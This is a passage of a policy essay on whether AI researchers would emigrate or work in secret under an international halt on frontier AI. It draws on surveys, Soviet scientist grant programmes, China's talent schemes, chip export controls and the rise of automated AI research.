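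"Professional opportunities" may include access to compute. In 2019 many academics could do respected work with a few chips, so they had less reason to mention compute, but nobody can train a frontier model with a few chips now. Many of the 87 researchers who stayed in America moved from universities to companies during those six years, and some of them must have accepted less freedom to publish in return for something they valued more.

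The 2019 survey is old, and only 21 of its respondents lived in China. People who were thinking about emigrating may also have been more willing to answer. Still, its main result suggests that a research ban could push researchers to leave. A ban would remove the professional opportunities that almost all respondents put first. Family would then be one of the strongest reasons to stay, but for a Chinese researcher in California it may be a reason to leave.

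Scientific excellence is not enough to attract people. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 2,314 readers of the journal Nature, mostly scientists in Europe and North America. More than 60% thought China would produce the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8% said they would move there. That survey covered scientists in general, but among AI researchers with Chinese first degrees surveyed in 2019, 53% put their chance of moving to China within three years above 25%.

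### Intentions and departures

Researchers consider leaving far more often than they leave. In the 2019 survey, 63% of respondents in the United States named at least one country they thought they had a better than 25% chance of moving to within three years. If they judged their chances correctly, at least 16% of all the U.S. respondents should have moved by late 2022. At the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about 7% would leave in three years.

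The comparison is rough because the two groups are different people, the pandemic stopped many moves, and a year's study abroad would count in the survey but might not show up in a LinkedIn check six years later. But both groups are AI researchers, and the predicted moves are more than twice the observed ones.

The same question arose for American science in general in 2025, when the Trump administration began to cut and delay research grants. *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, describes a survey of early-career biomedical scientists taken after the cuts and delays began. They were about 20 percentage points less likely to say they would stay in the United States than they remembered being six months earlier. Memory may exaggerate the change, since people who are angry now may remember having been happier than they were.

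By October 2026 the United States still had no national count of departing scientists. The American Institute of Physics found that physicists who completed doctorates in 2025 had left the country at the highest rate in 30 years. A coalition that campaigns for research funding reported that more than half of American states had lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes, but that would be true if only one scientist had left each of 26 states. An official at the Association of American Universities said that almost any university's head of research could name one or two top academics who had left, though a large university employs more than a thousand academics.

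Named cases are easier to find than totals. Scientists Leaving USA's *America's Brain Drain*, an online database, lists scientists who have gone abroad, in fields from biology to physics. Two of them are also the main examples in the Associated Press report. Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist, moved from California to Finland after her colleagues' grants stalled, and Christine Stawitz left a federal agency for a British university after her managers asked her to remove references to climate change from websites. A list of people who left can't show what share of scientists they represent.

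Departures have risen in at least one field, and the rest of the evidence fits anything from a modest to a large rise. The gap between how many academics intend to leave and how many have left may also shrink, because someone who decided to leave in 2025 might need two years to find a post, sell a house and move a family.

We can't infer much from this about frontier AI companies. Their staff depend on investors and customers, not federal grants, and the cuts did not stop their research. University AI groups were more exposed to the cuts. A halt would instead take away company researchers' work and leave scientists in other fields, such as marine biology, unaffected.

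### Belief in AI risk and loyalty to a laboratory

The 2019 survey's list of reasons did not include fear of AI or belief in an employer's mission. Moves between laboratories give some idea of how much these motives matter. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, publicly complained that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month.

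These people cared enough about AI risk to give up senior jobs, but they went to another company that builds frontier models because they trusted it more. Some researchers like them would probably welcome a halt that covered everyone. If a halt left a determined competitor outside, they might move there because they thought someone careful ought to be doing the work. A regime could not assume that worried researchers would stay.

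Loyalty can also move a whole workforce at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. The board reinstated him within days and the mass move never happened. The episode is the clearest example in AI of the kind of coordinated departure that would hurt a regime most, but the threat was easy to make because nobody needed a visa and few would have had to move house. A threat to follow a leader to Singapore or Abu Dhabi would be a much better test of whether researchers would leave a regime together.

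National loyalty can favor a different employer than pay or safety would, as two researchers named Yao Shunyu illustrate. One left OpenAI for Tencent, as KrASIA reports. The other left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China were about 40% of his reason. Though offended enough to leave, he chose another Western laboratory over a Chinese one. An automated search by name could easily merge the two men into one researcher who had worked at all four companies.

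Principles may influence most people at the start of a career less than these cases suggest. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis (2026)* surveyed computer science students in Canada and the United States, all from universities that taught some AI ethics. Of the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 65% had applied to at least one large technology company. The respondents were not AI researchers, though, and some may have had no objection to those companies.

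Researchers' beliefs could still affect who leaves. If Belrose is right that those who leave would be the least safety-conscious, a new laboratory in a non-participating state would have few people inclined to stop work when something looked dangerous.

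## Programmes that pay scientists to stay, return or come

Governments could also pay researchers to stay, whether or not they restrict travel. In the model of a researcher's decision, payment raises *S*, the value of staying, without closing the border. Western governments tried this on a large scale after the Soviet Union collapsed, mainly through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow.

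### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

Soviet institutes employed an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists in 1991, according to the science centres later set up in response. Many of the scientists lost most of their pay, and Western officials feared that they would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), and a similar centre followed in Ukraine.

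*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how the grants worked. A team proposed a civilian project, such as a cancer drug or a safer reactor. The team's government had to approve the proposal and certify the scientists' weapons experience. The donors then judged the science and checked that the work could not help a weapons programme. American officials rejected one plan for a rocket that could launch several satellites, because it could also have launched several warheads. They usually turned down teams in which fewer than half the scientists were senior weapons specialists.

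The centres paid scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, after checking the project's quarterly accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. A senior scientist who worked the maximum of 220 days would have earned about $4,600 a year, but of the roughly 6,500 on US-funded projects in 2000, three-quarters worked 100 days or fewer, and nearly half worked 50 or fewer.

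The scientists could go back to weapons research for the rest of the year. The grant agreements did not forbid it, and auditors could not see records of their other work. This mattered less to the donors than it would under a halt, because they mainly wanted to keep the scientists out of Iran, not to end Russian weapons research. A halt would have to pay researchers to give up all their restricted work and confirm that they had stopped.

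By early 2001 the centres had supported about 21,000 senior scientists, an estimated 28% to 70% of the total. Project funding came to $328.5 million, or about $15,600 per senior scientist, although some of it paid for junior staff and equipment. The National Research Council's *International Science and Technology Center* (2013) gives later totals of about 74,000 participants and more than $860 million for the Moscow centre alone, or roughly $11,600 per person over nearly two decades.

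The donors could reach only people the host government gave them access to. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal. In 2010 Russia announced it would leave the ISTC, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan. According to The Astana Times' *ISTC to be Headquartered at Nazarbayev University in 2015*, the centre's director thought Russian officials considered its work in Russia finished. Scher and colleagues expect a halt on AI might have to last for decades, so a payment scheme would have to survive many changes of government.

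The donors also struggled to pay the right people. A sister programme run by the US Department of Energy spent $309 million on 16,700 scientists, according to Physics Today's *DOE aid to Russian weapons scientists said to abet Iran*. In 2007 GAO concluded that many of them had never claimed any weapons experience. Bellona (2008), an environmental organisation, reports that this was true of more than half of the 6,450 scientists in the projects auditors sampled.

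An AI scheme could have a worse version of this problem. If experience of restricted research entitled people to a stipend, thousands of machine-learning engineers would have a reason to claim that experience, and students to acquire it. A cut-off date would discourage newcomers, but it would also exclude anyone who became capable of frontier work later.

### Did the grants keep scientists at home?

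*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) provides the main evidence that the grants changed scientists' intentions. Ball and Gerber surveyed just over 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes, and about a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea.

Ball reported in a 2004 lecture, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, that only 12% of scientists with Western grants would consider such a move, compared with 25% of those without. Older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing. Experience of weapons research made no difference. Most respondents also approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, so at least some scientists accept controls on their own profession.

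If the grants caused the whole 13-point difference, the donors paid about eight scientists for each one whose mind they changed. At $11,600 per scientist, changing one mind would have cost about $90,000, which is very cheap for nuclear or biological security.

But the grants probably did not cause all of it. Scientists who won them tended to have Western collaborators and may have preferred the West to Iran from the start. The donors also screened out institutes working with Iranian scientists in sensitive areas, so the people most open to such work were less likely to get a grant. Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group, but they were only 12% of the sample, or about 70 people. The US State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its own programme, and scientists hoping for another grant had a reason to give a reassuring answer. Russia's nuclear ministry kept the survey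 team out of its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons.

A different grant programme avoids most of the selection problem. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to Soviet scientists with at least three recent publications in leading journals. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared scientists who just met this rule with those who just missed it. The grant raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from a baseline of about 50%. It had no significant effect on emigration overall, but it cut emigration by 32 percentage points among scientists in Moscow who stayed in research. Separate grants for research teams seem to have made leaving easier, perhaps because they kept team leaders productive enough to find jobs abroad.

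These were basic scientists rather than weapons designers, and those who emigrated mostly went to the West. Still, the results suggest that research funding can keep people in science without keeping them in the country.

Few weapons scientists are known to have gone to the states that worried the donors. *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (Shalkovskyi, 2002) reviewed published reports on Russia's chemical and biological weapons experts and found very limited emigration, although Iran and Syria hired some. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons organisation, moved abroad, but nobody knows how many went to states of concern. One former institute director wrote that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992, when he was desperate for work.

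The grants were not the only reason most scientists did not leave for Iran. US-funded projects employed only 114 senior scientists in 1994, three years after the Soviet collapse, when pay had already fallen sharply. Most scientists therefore got through the worst early years without this money. Some moved to the West, and many found other work at home. Institute directors told GAO that about half their staff had left within two years, though most of those were junior scientists, technicians and support staff.

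Even if stipends had kept every Russian expert at home, knowledge could still have spread through foreign students trained in Russia. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, note that by the late 1990s concern had shifted to students who came to learn weapons technology. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course of this kind for Iranians in St Petersburg.

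### China's Young Thousand Talents

China's Young Thousand Talents programme began in 2010 and offered researchers, mostly under 40, generous funding if they moved to China full-time. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) compared people who accepted early offers with 73 who declined. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) reports that 339 accepted.

China attracted very good young scientists but tended to miss the best. According to SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, a Stanford summary of the study, those who declined had been publishing more and were much better established:

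| Before the offer | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The scientists who returned then published 27% more papers than similar scientists who stayed abroad. They were also last author, the position that usually marks the head of a laboratory, on 2.4 times as many papers. Larger budgets and teams explain much of this advantage, and returnees had no advantage in mathematics or theoretical physics, where researchers need little equipment. People who expected to do well in China may have been more likely to accept, so the programme may have raised output by less than these figures suggest.

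The offer worked best on people who could not run their own laboratory where they were. A research ban would put many established frontier researchers in that position, including some who would turn down such an offer today. Frontier AI research needs a lot of equipment, so a host country with plenty of chips could offer them access to those as well as a salary.

China's appeal to senior scientists has grown since those early offers. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* describes a 2026 working paper that tracked scientists who published in leading chemistry, physics and life-science journals. The number returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Over almost the same period, the more successful half of Chinese scientists in the United States became about three percentage points more likely to return, relative to the rest.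 Chemistry accounts for nearly all of that shift, and the study does not cover AI.

### How quickly a host can recruit

Cuts to American research funding in 2025 gave other countries a chance to recruit scientists. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that 44% of 916 scientists surveyed expected in March 2025 to stay in academia, down from 66% who recalled expecting to six months earlier.

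Aix-Marseille University in France opened a €15 million programme for about 20 researchers that month. Nearly 300 people applied within weeks. In late June the university welcomed the first eight, who were in the final stage of recruitment. In May the European Union announced €500 million over three years to attract researchers from abroad. Later that year, more than 100 scientists based in the United States applied for the EU's grants for senior researchers, several times as many as the year before.

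Canada's budget of November 2025 set aside C$1.7 billion over 13 years to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. In 2023, Canada had offered work permits to 10,000 holders of the American H-1B visa, and applications filled every place within two days. However, applying cost little and did not commit anyone to move.

China introduced its K visa in October 2025 for young foreign science and technology graduates, who do not need a job offer to apply. There seems to be no published count of AI researchers who have used it. As IANS reported, China still struggles to attract foreigners in AI, so the visa may be a weaker draw for them than home is for Chinese researchers abroad.

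A host can therefore receive its first arrivals about four months after announcing a programme, which is probably less time than governments would need to negotiate a halt. Companies can move even faster. Meta hired about 50 researchers and engineers for its new AI laboratory in a few months of 2025, though most of them did not have to emigrate.

### What AI researchers earn

The public schemes are small compared with the pay of leading AI researchers. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, which is more than 40% of what the European Union set aside for its whole three-year programme. That offer is an extreme case and does not show what most researchers earn.

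The ISTC's terms would not work now. It paid about five times the average Russian wage. Five times the average American wage is roughly $350,000, which many frontier researchers would regard as a large pay cut. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, though staff can't always sell such shares when they like, and a halt could make them worth much less.

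### What it would cost to pay them all

The table shows the yearly cost of paying the three groups counted earlier, at three salaries. The lowest is ordinary for a skilled engineer, the middle matches OpenAI's average stock award, and the highest is for people who could lead a frontier project.

| People paid | $200,000 each | $1.5 million each | $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $30 million | $225 million | $1.5 billion |
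| 5,000 | $1 billion | $7.5 billion | $50 billion |
| 70,000 | $14 billion | $105 billion | $700 billion |

A more realistic scheme would pay the top salary of $10 million only to the 150, the middle one to the other 4,850 frontier staff and the lowest to the remaining 65,000 people. This would cost about $22 billion a year, less than half the budget of the US National Institutes of Health. Leaving out the largest group would cut the cost to under $9 billion. Several rich governments could share either bill, though the larger would come to $440 billion over 20 years.

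Most of that money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose that 5% of the 5,000 would leave without the payment, and that paying everyone $1.5 million a year persuades half of those leavers to stay. The scheme would keep 125 people at $60 million each per year. If 30 of the 150 would leave, and paying everyone in that group $10 million a year kept half of the 30, each person kept would cost $100 million a year. Officials could save money by paying only the people likely to go, but then everyone would have a reason to threaten to leave.

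The salaries in the table might overstate what a government would have to pay, because a halt would stop companies in participating states from bidding for frontier researchers. The price of keeping a researcher would then depend on the best offer from outside those states. For example, a researcher might earn $300,000 a year in permitted work at home and be offered $2 million a year abroad. Over five years the foreign job pays $8.5 million more. If she would give up $3 million of that to avoid moving her family, a government would have to add $5.5 million to her pay at home, or $1.1 million a year. If the foreign laboratory raised its offer to $10 million a year, the government would have to add $9.1 million a year.

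Keeping chips out of non-participating states would also make it cheaper to pay researchers to stay at home, because a laboratory without chips has less reason to bid millions for them.

A large sum at the start could pay for a move, while one that researchers receive only after five years at home gives them a reason to stay. Companies already use delayed stock awards in this way. A payment programme under a halt could do the same, and could stop paying anyone who returned to restricted research, provided it could detect that they had.

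### Who would be hardest to pay off

Money would work best on people who like their present life and mainly fear losing their income. They probably include many engineers with children at school, and researchers who share the worries that led to the halt. University scientists might also accept a well-funded post in a neighbouring field.

Such a programme would work less well on people who are already rich. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down an offer from Meta that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta two months later, but few governments could have made him a comparable offer.

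Researchers who want above all to build frontier AI would be harder still to keep, because they couldn't do that work under a halt. When AI researchers say what would make them move, almost all mention professional opportunities. Some might be satisfied with medical AI or research on controlling AI, if they had a large team and plenty of supervised computing time. The senior German rocket engineers in Egypt may have left for better jobs elsewhere, but they could go on working in their own field.

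Payments would probably be least effective with researchers who think the danger is imaginary and would see the money as a bribe to abandon important work. Some would also have family in a country outside the agreement, or feel loyal to it. A scheme might keep thousands of their colleagues and still lose these researchers, and a new laboratory abroad may need only a few dozen of them to get started.

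## What researchers who leave could build

When Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, 11 people joined him, most of them researchers from laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, which roughly matched the best models then available. By then the company had hired many more people, raised about $12 billion and trained the model on at least 100,000 Nvidia chips. A small founding group can evidently reach the frontier in about two years if it can get staff, money and chips on that scale.

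Researchers who left to escape a halt would bring similar experience. They would still have to find chips, money, data and more colleagues, in a country whose government wanted the work done.

### Chips

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites would not bind non-participating states. Members would instead refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking inputs.

A country that already had chips would still have them if other countries refused to sell it more. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1, DeepSeek's leading model in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scaling up their calculation for 16 chips suggests that 1,000 H100s could perform that many in about seven weeks. At 2025 prices, those chips would cost around $31 million. Refusing to sell new chips would therefore not stop a moderately rich country from training a model like R1 if it had people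 who knew how. But R1 is far behind the best models of late 2026, and catching up with those would take many more chips.

The United States already tries to deny computing power to Chinese companies. Some of them could not import American chips, so they rented them in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

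Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast came a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot may keep some of its access. Still, its founder, Yang Zhilin, is one of the most successful researchers to have returned to China from the United States, and his company's pace depends on chips in third countries.

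This control on data centres depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it would not automatically cover a laboratory that Chinese emigrants founded in, say, France. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore partly to escape an earlier American restriction. A halt would have to deny chips to whole countries, as the MIRI draft does, or keep adding new companies to a list.

### Small experiments and large ones

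Much AI research needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated from the original papers how much computing each improvement had taken. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s.

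The transformer came from experiments on a single machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Other improvements need many chips for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method of dividing a training run among chips, took very little computation but used the equivalent of about 50 H100s at once.

Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware for it already. Emigrants could therefore continue much of their research in a country with only a few hundred chips.

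Researchers who leave might not be able to tell which of their ideas would work in large models. Barnett counted the experiments in the paper that introduced each improvement, but usually not the later work showing that it still helped in a large model. Scher cites experienced practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributed most of the progress it studied to changes whose benefits grow with scale. A team with 16 chips might invent something as important as the transformer and be unable to distinguish it from a dozen ideas that would fail in a larger run.

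Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, the secret work of companies such as OpenAI, and everything after pretraining. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully than the researchers who wrote those papers did. Scher acknowledges that it is still unsettled how far a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

The amount of hardware used for a typical improvement roughly doubled each year in Barnett's data. If that continued, the median improvement in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, and denying access to chips would then slow research as well as training.

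Researchers who left would know which ideas had already failed in large tests, and this knowledge would partly make up for a shortage of chips. It would also stay useful for longer than usual, because a successful halt would stop frontier AI from advancing at home.

### Data

Text from the public internet is available almost anywhere. The specialised data that companies buy or make for later stages of training is harder to get. Many developers have saved money through distillation, which means training on answers from a stronger company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing this. That is partly why Z.AI, a Chinese company, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, according to one of The Business Times' sources.

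On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4 instead. The company built it from an existing model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large. Skilled researchers can evidently make up for some of the chips and data they lack. But Z.AI started with a strong model and an established team, and emigrants might have neither.

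### Liang Mong-song

One well-documented case is that of Liang Mong-song, a chip expert who changed countries twice. He spent 17 years at TSMC, Taiwan's leading contract chipmaker. After he lost out on a promotion, the company moved him to a project that he thought wasted his abilities, and he left in 2009.

*The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) describes how Liang went to teach at a South Korean university linked to Samsung, where his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. In July 2011 he became chief technology officer of the Samsung division that makes processors, and five former TSMC colleagues joined him there. In December 2014 Samsung began mass-producing chips with a new kind of transistor, at least six months before TSMC.

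Samsung already had factories, money and manufacturing methods originally from IBM. Experts hired by TSMC for its lawsuit found that Samsung's chips had at first resembled IBM's and then grew steadily more like TSMC's. That suggests the engineers took knowledge with them, although the experts were working for TSMC, and Liang told the company that he had done nothing to let it down. Six people could not have built a chip business for Samsung from nothing, but they probably helped it overtake TSMC when it was already close behind.

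TSMC had tried to discourage such a move by withholding half of Liang's bonus shares, which he would forfeit if he joined a competitor within two years. He promised not to join Samsung, collected the shares in instalments, and took the Samsung post two months after the last instalment. Withholding the shares delayed his official move but did not keep him away from Samsung's engineers.

The court order came later still, in 2014, when an appeal ruling barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) reports that the ruling also forbade him to disclose TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff, and that Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld it in August 2015. The ban on disclosing staff information may have made it harder for Samsung to recruit his old colleagues. But he had worked openly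 for Samsung for nearly three years before the appeal ruling, and Samsung's new chips went into production seven months after it. The case mattered mostly as a precedent, because no Taiwanese court had previously barred an executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete agreement expired.

Liang joined SMIC in mainland China in 2017. Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* says he brought a team of 200 engineers. By the end of 2020 he had worked on SMIC's technology from the 28-nanometre generation down to 7 nanometres, then close to the most advanced in the world, according to Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020). SMIC's Taiwanese founder had also hired engineers from TSMC when he set up the company in 2000, according to Verdict.

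SMIC's progress then slowed. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes and SMIC has been unable to buy. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC's newest process was still an extension of its 7-nanometre technology. Measurements quoted in Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* put it well behind the 5-nanometre process that TSMC had been using for mass production since 2020.

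Another TSMC veteran, Chiang Shang-yi, achieved much less after his moves. Chiang, who once ran TSMC's research and was Liang's superior, left SMIC in 2019 to lead a chip start-up in Wuhan, which ran out of cash before it made anything. Wccftech's *China’s Top Chipmaker SMIC Loses Vice Chairman* reports that he returned to SMIC in December 2020 and left within a year, after the company failed to get advanced machines. He was at least as experienced as Liang, but he didn't have enough money in Wuhan or enough equipment at SMIC.

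These careers suggest that AI researchers who emigrate could quickly improve a laboratory that already had chips and staff, but would take much longer to create one. A shortage of equipment may not last, though. Huawei said in May 2026 that it had found a way to make far more advanced chips. If it can make them in quantity, it will have disproved the industry's belief that chips of 5 nanometres or below require EUV machines, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

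### Possible hosts

No government has offered to become a refuge from an AI halt. The countries below are candidates because they have at least some of what a frontier laboratory needs. The chip figures come from late 2025 announcements of approvals and plans, so the number of working chips today may be quite different.

| Possible host | Chips | Money | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | US approval for up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for one company in each | Sovereign funds worth hundreds of billions of dollars | High: American chips and military protection |
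| South Korea | Over 260,000 Nvidia chips planned; makes advanced memory chips | Large industrial groups | High: American troops, trade with China |
| Singapore | Imports its AI chips | State investor Temasek, about US$324 billion | High: small and dependent on trade |
| France | Growing data centres; home of Mistral | Mistral raised €1.7 billion in 2025 | Moderate: American chips, but a large European market and its own nuclear weapons |
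| Russia | Few advanced chips | Strained by war and sanctions | Low: already under sanctions, nuclear-armed |
| China, if it stayed out | Makes its own, behind the best | Very large | Low: less dependent on imports, nuclear-armed |

The Gulf states look the most plausible of the smaller candidates. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund reported assets of about $913 billion at the end of 2024, enough to pay for several companies like xAI. Abu Dhabi founded a university devoted to AI in 2019, recruited foreign academics to run it, and has released its own models. A GB300 is roughly as fast as two and a half H100s. At Scher and colleagues' rate, 35,000 GB300s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about three hours.

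But the Gulf states cannot easily replace those chips. The November rule restored licence requirements for three groups of countries, which include Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). American companies also run or rent some of the large data centres there and would have to obey American law. A Gulf government could seize the chips, but it would lose repairs, software updates and future supplies, and possibly American military protection.

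The same rule also required licences for chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the US commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to those countries would end up elsewhere. The United States can therefore already legally cut off chip sales to most of the likely hosts in Asia and the Gulf.

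If the United States and China both joined a halt, most countries with the money and chips to host a frontier laboratory would be easy to pressure. Russia would be harder to pressure, but it has few chips. France falls in between, since it could probably resist for longer than Singapore and already has a company that can train large models. China would be a very different host if it stayed out of the halt. It has the chips, the money and the largest supply of AI graduates, and many of DeepSeek's researchers have never worked outside China, so it would also need foreign researchers the least.

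### Private projects

Researchers who stayed in a participating state could continue only by breaking the law. A secret company could not sell its model openly, list its shares or sue a supplier that cheated it, so investors would have no obvious way to get their money back. Staff who now receive much of their pay in shares would risk prison for shares they could never sell. A large unlawful project would therefore need support from a government or from a rich backer who did not care about profit.

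A larger project also has more people who might report it. If each member of a secret project had a 5% chance of reporting it in any year, for example, the chance that someone would do so that year would be 23% for a group of five and 92% for a group of 50. Scher suggests copying an American scheme that gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the money the government collects. The scheme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

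None of this would deter a few people who trusted each other and believed that the ban was wrong. They would not need investors and might not care about lost pay. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui took such a risk in biology. He secretly edited the genes of human embryos, which scientists had widely condemned, and announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born. A court sent him to prison for three years. He revealed the work himself because he wanted recognition, and AI researchers with the same motive might reveal theirs too.

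A small group could not train a frontier model on a few chips, but its members could find a better method and, without emigrating, publish it or pass it to a laboratory outside the regime. This is probably the most serious risk from small private projects, though it depends on someone else having the chips to use the method.

### When AI does more of the research

All of this assumes that people do the research, which is becoming less true. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the first of two reports with that title, OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

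In the second report, published in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so 46% is not the share of all research that AI could do.

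METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar trend at Anthropic. In November it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

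In the near term, automation could make talent flight more dangerous, because each emigrant could do more. OpenAI's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Thirty emigrants using AI at that rate might do work that once took a hundred people. Their AI use would cost $18 million over a year of 250 working days, an amount a rich host country could easily afford.

Researchers who leave would first need access to a capable model. Companies in participating states could refuse to serve them, and American companies already try to limit how Chinese developers use their models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes those developers as losing access to chips and to American models at the same time. But nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so a host country could run such a model on its own chips. That would leave fewer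 chips for experiments, so chip denial would slow the host's research by limiting both its use of the model and its experiments.

Over a longer period, controls on people would matter less as AI systems became capable of doing AI research. Scher points out that these systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. But governments could monitor them closely without the legal and moral objections that monitoring people in the same way would raise. His list of verification measures therefore includes preventing the creation and spread of such systems.

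OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and governments could easily take longer than that to negotiate a halt. If the company succeeds, a government outside the agreement may be more interested in getting a copy of that system than in recruiting the people who built it.
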